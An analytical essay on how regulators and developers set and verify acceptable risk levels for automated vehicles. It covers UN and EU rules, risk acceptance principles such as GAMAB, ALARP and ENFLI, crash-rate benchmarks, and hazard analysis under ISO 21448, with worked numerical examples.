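A broken claim means that the argument the authority accepted is no longer sound, though the car may still be safe enough to drive. The developer has to fix the car, restrict its use or find a better argument. The developer could also raise the threshold, so an authority should ask for a justification whenever a threshold changes. UL 4600 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer, so these decisions still require judgement.

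Discussions about how to apply the UN rules also cover safety performance indicators. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that tested possible indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 dataset. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the best reported result came from the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, this indicator would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. It is useful for comparing large amounts of driving, but an alarm based on it would mostly go off when nothing was wrong, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

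According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE, an engineering society, proposed guidance under which a problem found in service counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents an unreasonable risk within the operational design domain (ODD). This is almost circular, because it gives no frequency or severity at which the risk becomes unreasonable. A threshold agreed in the safety case before launch would give the authority a firmer standard to enforce.

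### China's mandatory standard

China helped write the global regulation but is also preparing its own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation was based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. In July, a mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems was going through approval (Huang, 2026, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*).

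How far China departs from the UN approach depends on what the extra detail concerns. If it consists of fixed tests and thresholds, authorities will have less to interpret. For example, if a standard required a car to drive past 400 specified road signs without braking, a car that braked at one of them would fail, however good its maker's argument, and two laboratories should reach the same verdict. The developer would also know what to aim for, but it could tune the software to those 400 signs without fixing how the car responds to others. If the extra detail concerns documents and company processes, the standard would be mandatory, but assessors would still have to judge an argument about safety.

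### Flexible rules and uneven judgement

The UN approach can accommodate unforeseen designs. Japan has already raised the case of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Such a system has no separate perception software to test for misread signs, so a rule prescribing component tests would not fit it. A manufacturer could still base its argument on the behaviour of the whole car, but the reviewer would have a harder job because the model's decisions are difficult to explain and its errors difficult to reproduce.

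A drawback of this flexibility is that authorities may accept different levels of safety. Suppose one authority approves a system that causes one serious injury in 10 million km, while another would allow no more than one in 50 million km. If 10,000 such cars each drive 50,000 km a year, the first standard allows 50 serious injuries a year and the second allows 10. Under the 1958 agreement, the manufacturer can use the first authority's approval in the second country. A company with a weak case therefore has a reason to apply to the authority it expects to be least strict.

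Authorities may also differ in what they can check. Reviewing the braking claim alone requires an understanding of statistics, simulation and the behaviour of following drivers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation contends that no jurisdiction currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the global regulation expects. The group proposes document audits in place of approval before launch, and its members would benefit from lighter review, but the shortage it describes is plausible. An authority without enough experts may check that the case is complete and well organised without finding out whether it is true.

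The UN bodies have started to work on these problems. A new workshop, which first met on 15 October 2026, lets countries and industry compare how they interpret the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the drafting group expects to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, and its list of possible topics includes safety case requirements and the provisions on mutual recognition.

Authorities have good reason to leave the methods open, but less reason to leave the level of safety open too. They could let each manufacturer argue in its own way and still require every safety case to state the predicted rate of serious injury, with its uncertainty, in the same units. Even without first agreeing on a limit, authorities could then see how far apart their decisions were.

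Manufacturers may resist even that much comparison. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants strict protection for confidential information and insists that what assessors learn from one company's system should not influence how they assess a competitor's. This is fair to the competitor, which can't see the standard its rival has met. But an authority that had approved a system with one serious injury in 50 million km could not hold the next applicant to the same figure unless the rules required it.

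## How the acceptable level of risk is chosen

Neither ISO 21448 nor the 2026 UN rules set a numerical limit on how many people an automated driving system may injure, so the developer has to derive one. Engineers have general rules for this, called risk acceptance principles. ISO lists four, and Betschinske and colleagues know of only one alternative. The choice of principle can change the limit for the same car by a factor of a thousand. Even people who agree on a principle may disagree about which human drivers to compare the car with.

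### Five ways to set a limit

*Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) takes three of the principles from the European railway standard EN 50126 and applies them to cars that drive themselves on motorways.

The simplest principle is "at least as good as the existing system", or GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*. The developer takes the risk of an equivalent system already in use as the maximum acceptable risk. For a motorway system, Junietz and colleagues use the risk of manual driving on German motorways. If human drivers there caused two deaths per billion km, the new system could cause up to two as well. The limit applies to total risk, so the system may do worse in some situations if it does better in others.

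Under the principle of positive risk balance, matching human drivers is not enough. A German government ethics commission took this position, arguing that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. BMW adopted the principle for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, write the criterion as

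k × (system's injury rate) < (human injury rate)

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. The system has to meet this condition for injuries of any kind, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths. The paper illustrates the calculation with made-up statistics of 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving. If k is 2, the limits are:

| Outcome | Human drivers, per billion hours | Limit for the system, per billion hours |
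|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 900 | 450 |
| Severe or fatal injury | 150 | 75 |
| Death | 10 | 5 |

Checking each level separately prevents a developer from trading one kind of harm for another. Suppose a system caused 1,000 slight injuries, 70 severe ones and 5 deaths in a billion hours. Compared with human drivers, it would halve the deaths and severe injuries, but it would fail even without a safety factor because its 1,075 injuries exceed the human total of 900. A developer could instead weight the outcomes by severity, though crash statistics cannot determine which method is right. For one of their charts, Junietz and colleagues assume that each step up in severity is ten times as bad as the last, but they note that no standard weighting exists. If a slight injury counts as 1, a severe one as 10 and a death as 100, human drivers score 3,150 and the system scores 2,200, which makes the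 system 30% better.

Werling and colleagues also exclude collisions that other road users caused and the system could not have prevented. This is reasonable for judging the system's driving, but the developer has to exclude the same kind of collision from the human figures. Otherwise, if half of the injuries in the human figures come from such collisions, a system that drives exactly like a human will appear twice as safe as a human.

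Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) bases the acceptable risk on the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about ten, rather than on the risk of driving. Under EN 50126, a single technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate to anyone's risk of dying, since people are exposed to several systems at once. Using recent mortality figures, Junietz and colleagues calculate a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year, or one death a year among 400,000 people. They put the risk of dying on the road at roughly 10⁻⁴ a year, about 40 times higher.

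To apply this annual limit, the developer has to estimate how long people spend in or near the vehicles. The limit works out at 10⁻⁷ per hour for someone exposed for 25 hours a year, and 10⁻⁸ per hour for someone exposed for 250 hours. A robotaxi company that attracts regular customers would therefore have to make its cars safer to stay within the same annual limit.

The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle sets a duty to reduce risk rather than a single acceptable level. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefit, and risk below a lower limit requires no action. Between the two limits, the developer must reduce the risk until further measures would cost too much for what they achieve. EN 50126 gives no values for the limits, but Junietz and colleagues cite a consultancy that puts them at about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ per person per year, roughly the risks of dying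 on the road and of being struck by lightning.

ALARP is the only one of the five principles that still requires something of a developer whose system is already safer than the benchmark. Suppose a better radar costs €200 per car in a fleet of 100,000 and would prevent four deaths over the life of the cars. People could reasonably disagree about whether to pay that €5 million per death prevented. If the radar cost €20 per car, the figure would fall to €500,000, and the developer would find it hard to justify leaving the radar out, even if the cars were already much safer than human drivers.

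The newest principle, "effectively no fleet incidents" (ENFLI), dates from a 2023 workshop paper by Stellet, Ebel and Müller. *What is an acceptable risk?*, a conference talk preview from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, explains the reasoning. A rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour looks tiny to an individual driver, but if 100,000 cars each use a system for 1,000 hours, or 100 million hours in total, the chance of at least one death is about 10%. With a million cars it is 63%. ENFLI's proponents say mature safety-critical systems in cars do better than this in practice. They would set the rate so low that nobody expects a single critical event during the product's lifetime.

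ENFLI counts violations of safety goals, the top-level safety requirements in ISO 26262, instead of deaths. The standard grades these goals from A to D, with D the most critical. In the simplest version of ENFLI, a violation of a D goal counts in full and each step down divides the weight by ten, so 100 violations of a B goal count as much as one violation of a D goal. Experts can adjust the weights, but the method may be unusable where they have no sound basis for adjusting them.

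ENFLI makes good sense for an emergency braking system, which adds its own errors to those of a driver who is still in charge, but less sense for a system that replaces the driver. If human drivers would cause 100 deaths over the hours a fleet operates, and the fleet causes one, that death would still count against the fleet under ENFLI. The limit also depends on who owns the cars. Ten small companies could each meet it with a system that a single company owning all their cars could not release.

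The table below expresses the five principles in roughly the same units, for someone exposed for 250 hours a year and a fleet that drives 100 million hours. It uses the indicative figure in EU law, 100 deaths per billion hours, as the rate at which human drivers cause deaths.

| Principle | Deaths allowed per billion hours |
|---|---|
| At least as good as the existing system | 100 |
| Positive risk balance, with k = 2 | Fewer than 50 |
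| Minimum endogenous mortality | 10 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Never above 400; further reduction required down to 0.4 where the cost is reasonable |
| Effectively no fleet incidents, with at most a 1% chance of a death | 0.1 |

The units do not match perfectly, since MEM and ALARP concern the risk to one person and the others concern the risk to everyone a vehicle might kill. Before anyone had proposed ENFLI, Junietz and colleagues found that the principles gave "comparable and consistent results" across a fairly broad range. That description is generous, because GAMAB and MEM differ by a factor of ten, which would also mean a tenfold difference in test distance.

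### Which human drivers, and which crashes

GAMAB and positive risk balance both require a human crash rate. Michigan's records show 3.00 crashes per million miles, the figure to which Liu and colleagues tuned their simulated traffic. The next table starts from that rate and applies some invented but plausible adjustments:

| Benchmark | Assumption | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded crashes, all drivers, all roads | None | 3.00 |
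| Including unrecorded crashes | Half of all crashes go unrecorded | 6.00 |
| Sober, attentive drivers only | Other drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 30% of the crashes | 2.33 |
| City streets only | They carry 40% of the miles and 70% of the crashes | 5.25 |
| Other roads only | The remaining 60% of the miles and 30% of the crashes | 1.50 |

A robotaxi with 4 crashes per million miles would beat two of these benchmarks and fail three. The right benchmark depends on where the robotaxi drives and which crashes the company counts. If it drives only in the city and its sensors log even minor crashes, the fair benchmark is the rate of all crashes on city streets, including unrecorded ones, which on these assumptions is 10.5 per million miles. Restricting the benchmark to sober, attentive drivers lowers it to about 8.2. If the company counts only crashes serious enough to enter the state's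 records, the benchmark for sober, attentive drivers halves to 4.1, which the robotaxi barely beats.

The developer also has to check whether a collision between two cars counts once or twice in the human data. If the developer logs every collision involving one of its cars and compares the total with a figure that counts each collision once, its cars will look up to twice as bad as they are.

Measuring crashes per hour instead of per mile changes the result again. At an average of 30 mph, 3.00 crashes per million miles equals 90 per million hours. A robotaxi that has the same crash rate per mile but averages 15 mph in traffic has only 45 per million hours. By this measure it looks twice as safe, although a passenger on a given trip runs the same risk. A rate per hour suits a vehicle that people use for a fixed time, but most people take a taxi to reach a destination.

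Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022), in *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, found that such choices can change the outcome drastically. They criticise developers for relying on average fatality or crash rates that often ignore the ODD and the drivers' characteristics, and for not justifying their choice of criterion. They also object to averaging across states instead of across vehicles, since a test fleet is a sample of vehicles. Suppose one state has 450 deaths in 90 billion km and another has 100 deaths in 10 billion km. Averaging the two states' rates gives 7.5 deaths per billion km, but dividing their total deaths by their total distance gives 5.5. A developer that used the first figure would accept 36% more deaths per km than human drivers cause.

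Their last complaint is that a developer may convert its criterion into a test distance without stating which scenarios the test must include, so two companies with the same criterion and distance may have tested their systems in very different scenarios.

Restricting the ODD can make the driving easier and the benchmark stricter. Werling and colleagues point out that if human drivers have fewer crashes in the remaining conditions, the system must also have fewer to achieve a positive risk balance. If a company takes its cars off busy city streets, they have to crash less than human drivers do on the quieter ones, which lowers the benchmark in the table above from 5.25 crashes to 1.50.

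### The indicative target in EU law

The EU has put a number on acceptable risk into law, though only in a footnote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This standard is weaker than the one in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which specifies a competent and careful driver for the manual vehicle. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, attribute the UN wording to both regulations, but the EU definition does not mention competence or care.

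Under Annex II, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art in technology, where such information exists. A footnote suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, for bringing a system to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

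*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the experts it consulted read the rule. It calls the footnote "merely one example". A manufacturer may use deaths per km or per trip, a measure of injuries or collisions, or a qualitative criterion, as long as it can show that the system is at least as safe as comparable services in the same ODD. The manufacturer has to identify those services itself, such as taxis for a robotaxi or trucks for automated freight between depots. If the data are too coarse, it can propose a criterion based on expert judgement.

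They have good reason to treat the figure as an example, because it is an average for the whole transport system and a fixed rate per hour allows more deaths per kilometre at lower speeds. A truck averaging 100 km/h would be allowed one death per billion km, while a shuttle averaging 20 km/h would be allowed five.

Ciuffo and colleagues also give reasons for a stricter target. Aggregate data combine careful and careless drivers, and cars with and without modern crash avoidance technology. Data on fatal accidents are especially skewed, since the people involved are not typical of competent and careful drivers. The manufacturer may also consider that the public tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than crashes by ordinary ones. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest raising the criteria over time. None of this is binding, so a manufacturer can still argue for the average driver as its benchmark,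 and the authority must decide whether the argument is good enough.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking, but left the definition of unreasonable risk and the footnote unchanged. A valet parking system must now avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path, regardless of its average record. This rule is more realistic in a car park than on a motorway because the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h. At that speed, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs a little over 4 m to stop once the brakes are fully on. It would still hit a child who stepped out 2 m ahead, so the developer has to make the car drive very slowly past places where a child could be hidden.

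### Laws that require different levels of safety

Nolte and colleagues reviewed UN, EU, German and British rules to find out what the drafters mean by safety and risk. They distinguish an absolute idea of safety, in which no risk is tolerable, from the relative idea that engineers almost always mean, in which a sufficiently low risk is tolerable.

The German ordinance on autonomous vehicles fares worst in their review because it mixes the two. One paragraph requires that operating the vehicle not endanger life and limb at all, and the authority must withdraw a permit if it cannot rule out such a danger. Another requires that the vehicle not add significantly to the general risk typical of local traffic. An annex calls for tests that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

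The developer of the car that brakes at misread signs can't rule out that another vehicle will hit the car from behind, so a literal reading of the first paragraph would keep it off the road. The second paragraph would allow approval if rear-end collisions were about as common as in local traffic, and the annex would require them to be rarer. A court might eventually decide which reading applies, but the developer has to set its acceptance criterion years earlier.

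Nolte and colleagues consider the UN and EU rules more consistent, although neither text defines risk or safety. It is also unclear which harms count. A developer that compares its system with a careful driver could get a different answer depending on whether it measures injuries, traffic violations or disruption of traffic. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the most clearly relative standard. Vehicles must be "acceptably safe", and the government must write safety principles that secure a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

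Nolte and colleagues recommend that regulators remove the contradictions, consider harms beyond physical injury, and encourage developers to record the reasons for their trade-offs. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may injure fewer people but also be of little use. If the law is written as though this trade-off didn't exist, engineers will still make it, but they will have a reason not to write it down. Clearer wording would show which decisions legislators have made and which they have left to the manufacturer, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

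### Whether a lower total is enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, and William Widen, a law professor, think a developer can meet a net target and still release an unacceptable car. A net figure is the total harm human drivers would have caused minus the total harm the system causes. It can hide a shift of risk from one group to another and behaviour that would count as negligent in a human driver.

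Suppose a fleet has these invented death rates:

| People killed, per billion km | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car itself | 6 | 2 |
| People in other vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The total falls by 30%, which satisfies GAMAB and, with a small safety factor, positive risk balance. But the fleet kills twice as many pedestrians and cyclists, and most of the benefit goes to its customers. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defence systems that draws on car safety, reports that Koopman and Widen call this kind of trade-off a "risk subsidy", in which good results elsewhere offset unacceptable behaviour under particular conditions.

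Research on attitudes to risk gives some support to treating the groups differently. Junietz and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted a risk of death at work of about 10⁻⁵ a year. The accepted level was ten times lower for risks they had not chosen, such as a train crash, and a hundred times lower for major technologies such as nuclear power. Cyclists don't choose the risk from a robotaxi, whereas its passengers do. The comparison is limited, because cyclists already put up with a much higher risk from human drivers that they didn't choose either.

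A developer can deal with risk that shifts from one group of road users to another by setting a separate limit for each group. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* takes a step toward this by calculating the current risk per distance driven on German city streets, both for users of automated vehicles and for several groups of other road users. With separate limits, the developer has more limits to meet and fewer deaths in each group from which to estimate the death rate under human driving.

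Negligent driving is harder to account for with any rate. Suppose a fleet's cars sometimes fail to stop at one type of pedestrian crossing, and the company knowingly postpones the repair because the fleet's overall record is still better than that of human drivers. A person who ran someone over at a crossing could not defend themselves in court by pointing to 20 years of careful driving. Koopman and Widen see no reason to let a company use its fleet average as the same kind of defence. Even with separate limits for each group, the cars could still meet the limits despite this fault if they were safe enough around pedestrians everywhere else.

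ISO 21448 supports them on this point by requiring that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users, a condition Putze and colleagues quote. The faulty crossing is a known scenario, so a good average does not make its risk acceptable. But the standard does not define how much risk to a specific road user is unreasonable, and the condition covers only scenarios the developer knows about. A company that investigates its near-misses thoroughly will therefore have to meet the condition for more scenarios than one that does not.

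Nolte and colleagues share much of this concern but disagree with how Koopman and Widen address it. In a 2024 paper, Koopman and Widen proposed a wider concept of "loss" that includes harm to society and the death of animals. Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk already cover such losses if harm includes violations of things people value, such as mobility or lawful conduct. The disagreement is mostly about terms, since a developer would have to consider the faulty crossing under either definition.

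The most serious objection to Koopman and Widen is that refusing a net improvement means more people die. Suppose the fleet in the table would drive a billion km in the coming year, replacing the same amount of human driving, and that the company needs a year to bring pedestrian and cyclist deaths back to 2. Seven people would die that year if the company released the cars now, and 10 if it waited, with two fewer deaths among pedestrians and cyclists but five more among people in vehicles. Someone who insists on waiting has to explain why the distribution of risk matters more than those five lives.

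Junietz and colleagues cite Airbus accident data in which each new generation of airliners at first had a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already flying, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. They think automated vehicles may follow the same pattern, and argue that delaying them could lead to many deaths because the systems should improve with experience.

This argument is weaker than the one about the 7 and the 10, where the fleet is already safer than human drivers on its first day. An airliner that starts out more dangerous than its predecessors fails both GAMAB and positive risk balance, and its first passengers bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. The early rates also come from few flights, so one or two crashes can change them a lot. Aviation also has strict reporting of accidents and critical situations, which Junietz and colleagues consider essential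 to the improvement. A car company without comparable monitoring can't count on the same improvement.

The comparison of 7 deaths with 10 also depends on assumptions that may be false. If half of the fleet's trips would otherwise have been made by train or not at all, human drivers would have covered only 500 million km and killed 5 people. Delaying the release would then save two lives, ignoring the few deaths on the railway. The company may also have a better choice than releasing the system everywhere or not at all, such as starting on motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians.

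### What evidence can change

Some of this dispute is about facts. Death and injury rates for each group of road users would show whether a fleet shifts risk from one group to another. If pedestrians and cyclists were also safer around automated cars, and the company repaired known faults promptly, Koopman and Widen would have much less to object to. Their opponents would have a weaker case if repairs took days instead of a year, since waiting for them would then do almost no harm, or if passenger surveys showed that most trips do not replace human driving. Early experience with several fleets could also show whether cars that start out less safe than human drivers become safer than them, and how many people are hurt before they do.

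Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect data. Someone who knew every number in the table could still refuse to accept two more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists for five fewer in vehicles. People could also still disagree about the safety factor k, how much weight to give a death relative to a slight injury, and whether the standard should be the average driver or the careful one. *Risk Management Core* points out that criteria also differ in form, from deaths per year to an overall balance of risk, and that someone has to decide how to weigh several kinds of risk against each other.

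Public opinion can inform these choices, but it is a poor basis for them on its own. Junietz and colleagues warn that a fatal crash in the first days of service could happen by chance and turn people against a system, even if its risk is acceptable by every principle they examined. The public could also accept a system that is too dangerous, since a fleet with a serious fault may go months without killing anyone.

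It matters who makes these value judgements. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer proposes the criteria and an approval authority reviews them. In Britain, a minister must set out the principles, which at least makes a politician answerable for them. A company can calculate how many pedestrians its cars will kill and how many passengers they will save, but it has no special authority to decide that the exchange is fair, and it earns money only from the passengers.

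## Whether hazard analysis can support a numerical limit

Once a developer has a limit on injuries, it has to connect that limit to something testers can count, such as unwarranted stops. In a hazard analysis, analysts list the ways the car could hurt someone, and the developer uses the list to convert the limit into test targets. If the list has gaps or the conversion is wrong, a car can pass every test and still injure more people than the limit allows.

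Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied how ISO 21448 handles this step. They want developers to be able to validate risk numerically, but found that neither the standard's definitions nor the conversion equation in its Annex C is sound enough for that.

### Agreeing on what to count

ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour. It defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies as contributing to hazardous behaviour, but never defines hazardous behaviour itself. Its diagrams show only that a triggering condition activates an insufficiency, which causes hazardous behaviour, which may then lead to a hazard, so each term depends on the others.

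Putze and colleagues define a hazard as any potential source of harm, as a general ISO guide on safety does. This removes the circularity from their definition of hazardous behaviour, which refers to hazards.

The definitions affect the numbers. In some of ISO's examples, the collision itself is the hazard. For the car that brakes at misread signs, controllability would then depend only on seat belts and airbags. If the hazard is the sudden stop, controllability also includes the chance that the van driver behind brakes in time. Two teams could therefore enter very different figures in the same equation and both cite the standard. Putze and colleagues prefer to define the hazard as an earlier event in the chain, because emergency braking and other measures can still work until impact. They would also count the system's own reactions as part of controllability, which the current definition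 limits to the people involved.

"Hazardous event" is ambiguous too. A reader of ISO 21448 can take it to mean an occurrence at a point in time, or use the older ISO 26262 definition, a combination of a hazard and a situation, which may last a while. If a car follows a lorry too closely for ten minutes, it is unclear whether to count one event or hundreds. Putze and colleagues restrict the term to a point in time, to match ISO 21448's definition of an event.

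### Probabilities that depend on the car

In the Annex C equation, the probabilities of exposure, of failing to avoid the harm and of severe injury each depend only on the previous step. Putze and colleagues point out that each should depend on all the earlier steps.

For the braking car, the severity figure should describe collisions that follow an unwarranted stop with another vehicle close behind. An analyst who reads the equation literally could use the figure for all rear-end collisions, many of which happen at low speed in queues. Suppose one in ten rear-end collisions causes a serious injury, but one in five does when the collision follows a sudden stop on a motorway. With the general figure, the calculated tolerable rate of stops would be twice as high as it should be.

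One factor can also affect several steps. Werling and colleagues, whose framework BMW used to release its traffic-jam system, give the example of lorries, whose length can make them hard for the software to track. The car's crash protection may also work differently in a collision with a lorry. Multiplying an average tracking error by an average injury risk would not account for that connection.

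The annex also assumes that the developer knows the three probabilities from field data. But they depend partly on how the driverless car behaves, including which route it chooses. Suppose field data from ordinary cars show another vehicle dangerously close behind 10% of the time. For a driverless car that prefers busy main roads, or drives a little slower than the traffic around it, the figure might be 20%. A system that works only in traffic jams would almost always have a vehicle that close behind, though at speeds where a collision is less likely to cause serious injury.

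Exposure may also depend on the triggering condition. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this dependence if they use exposure to argue that a risk is low. If most of the confusing signs stand at busy motorway exits, the average gap between vehicles on the whole motorway is the wrong figure.

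Errors of this kind compound because the probabilities are multiplied together. In the earlier calculation, each of the three probabilities was 0.1, so one unwarranted stop in 1,000 caused a serious injury. If each is really 0.2, one in 125 causes a serious injury. The tolerable rate then falls eightfold, from one stop in 10,000 km to one in 80,000 km, and the test distance rises from about 30,000 km to about 240,000 km. A car that only just met the original limit would seriously injure someone every 1.25 million km instead of every 10 million km.

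### Two ways to be hit by falling ice

The annex also traces each harm to a single hazardous behaviour, although several behaviours can cause the same injury. Putze and colleagues illustrate this with a lorry with sheets of ice on it.

In the first case, the car's sensors only partially detect the lorry's load, so the car does not leave a larger gap, and the ice falls and hits it. In the second case, the car detects the falling ice and swerves, but its developers specified an inadequate manoeuvre. A basic collision-avoidance system cuts the manoeuvre short because there is a vehicle in the next lane, and the ice hits the car.

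To cover both cases, Putze and colleagues replace the single product with a sum over every combination of triggering condition (T), hazardous behaviour (B) and hazardous event (E) that can lead to the harm:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T)

The vertical line means "given", so P(B | T) is the probability of the behaviour when the triggering condition is present. If the criterion concerns injuries of a certain severity, each product gets one more factor for that. With invented figures per winter trip, the two cases look like this:

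| Step | Car stays too close | Car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Ice on the lorry ahead: 1 in 100 | Ice falling from it: 1 in 1 million |
| Hazardous behaviour | Does not increase the gap: 1 in 2 | Starts to swerve: 3 in 10 |
| Hazardous event | Ice falls while the car is too close: 1 in 10,000 | Vehicle in the next lane: 1 in 5 |
| Harm | Ice injures someone: 1 in 10 | Ice injures someone: 1 in 2 |
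| Product | 5 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

The two products sum to 8 in 100 million. An analyst who considered only the first case would miss three eighths of that. If the car used motorways more often and therefore met twice as many icy lorries, both products would double, even if its sensors and swerving stayed the same.

Adding the products can count an injury twice, for instance when a car that is already too close also swerves, so the true probability is at most the sum. If this estimate is too cautious to be useful, the developer can subtract the overlaps, but then has to find out how often the cases coincide.

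Swerving can also cause a side collision, a rollover or a collision with oncoming traffic. Each is a separate harm with its own sum, so a developer with a limit on total injuries has to add those sums too.

### Dividing the limit

If several behaviours can injure people, they have to share the limit. Suppose the braking car has ten hazardous behaviours, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and the developer divides the limit equally. Each gets one serious injury in 100 million km instead of 10 million. The next table shows the effect on unwarranted stops, at 95% confidence:

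| Assumption | Tolerable rate of unwarranted stops | Distance to drive without one |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 0.1, whole limit | One in 10,000 km | 30,000 km |
| Probabilities of 0.2, whole limit | One in 80,000 km | 240,000 km |
| Probabilities of 0.1, a tenth of the limit | One in 100,000 km | 300,000 km |
| Probabilities of 0.2, a tenth of the limit | One in 800,000 km | 2.4 million km |

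The developer can avoid the tenfold increase by counting all ten behaviours together. If they are equally dangerous, 30,000 km without any of them gives 95% confidence that their combined rate is within the limit. But a car that often does something only slightly hazardous would fail this test almost at once. Separate shares take longer to test, but the developer can give a larger share to behaviours that are hard to prevent and test each behaviour by a different method.

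In the five-step model from Betschinske and colleagues, each hazardous behaviour has its own benchmark. This works if the benchmarks do not overlap. For example, unwarranted braking might be allowed to cause no more rear-end collisions than human drivers do, while another behaviour is measured against a different type of crash. If ten behaviours shared one benchmark and each could use the whole limit, they could together cause ten times the intended harm while passing every test.

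Werling and colleagues criticise ISO 26262 for a related reason. Its implicit risk limit is the same for every hazard, however many hazards there are, whereas a comparison with human drivers depends on the total. In their framework, each hazard scenario gets a provisional share of the limit, and engineers shift the shares as they learn how well the system performs. The published examples use simplified figures:

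- A tree falls onto the motorway just in front of the car. Assuming one such tree in Germany every five years, and a car that doesn't react at all, the rate of severe injuries is 0.6 per billion hours. That is 0.4% of the rate for human drivers in the same paper, so the developer accepts it and does nothing.
- The car changes lanes when it should not. If the sensors can't realistically achieve the required failure rate, the developer leaves automatic lane changes out of the product.
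- The vehicle ahead steers around a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, and a tenth of the resulting collisions would be fatal. With a share of one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react in only one of 2 million encounters.

The shares also affect each other. Software may brake only after a sensor has detected something repeatedly, which helps avoid braking for objects that are not there but delays braking for real obstacles. A stricter limit on unwarranted stops can therefore make it harder to stay within the limit for the blocked lane.

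### Hazards removed by a yes-or-no question

ISO 21448 has an early screening step that drops hazards that are controllable in general or cause no harm. This step does not account for degrees of severity or controllability, or for how often the situation arises. Putze and colleagues call this a step back from ISO 26262, which grades all three, and complain that ISO 21448 gives no reason for it.

Hazards that are controllable "in general" can still occasionally hurt someone. Suppose the car also slows gently for no reason once every 100 km, and analysts exclude this hazard because following drivers nearly always cope. If one in a million of these slowdowns leads to a serious injury, they cause one serious injury every 100 million km, which is a tenth of the limit. Ten exclusions with the same injury rate would use up the limit, leaving no allowance for injuries from unwarranted stops.

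The "no harm" option has the opposite problem because, strictly speaking, it never applies. A hazard is by definition a potential source of harm, so its probability of causing harm can't be exactly zero. Putze and colleagues suggest changing the option to "no harm in general", though that would leave some small risks out of the total.

The coarse screening can be stricter than a graded one, however. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, gives the example of a driver assistance system that allows hands-off driving on motorways. The car is on a similar road next to a motorway, the software mistakes one for the other, and the driver accepts its offer to take over the steering. Under ISO 26262, this hazard is too rare and too easy to control to receive a safety grade. Under ISO 21448, it stays in the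 analysis because neither severity nor controllability is zero. (In another passage, the paper gives a stricter rule that would keep a hazard if either one is above zero.)

The screening is a reasonable way to decide which hazards deserve attention. A developer comparing a total with a numerical limit should also estimate what the excluded hazards contribute, or reserve part of the limit for them.

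### Hazards that nobody has listed

Putze and colleagues assume in their formula that harm occurs only through a combination on the list. The sum is an upper bound on the risk from known hazards only. A team that overlooks half of the hazards also gets a lower total than one that finds them all, so a less thorough analysis makes the system look safer.

Werling and colleagues know of no method that is guaranteed to find every hazard. They first list what the car might do wrong and the situations in which that would matter, and leave the causes for later. This makes the search easier because there are far fewer ways for a car to brake, steer or accelerate wrongly than there are reasons why it might. Rain, for example, makes the car more likely to brake too late, but they leave it out of the first list because, in their view, it does not change the consequences.

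One reason to set test targets on behaviours where possible is that a count of unwarranted stops on the road, for example, includes stops with unknown causes. Testing known triggers one at a time leaves those stops out. Testers who count behaviours will still miss any behaviour that isn't on their list, because they aren't looking for it.

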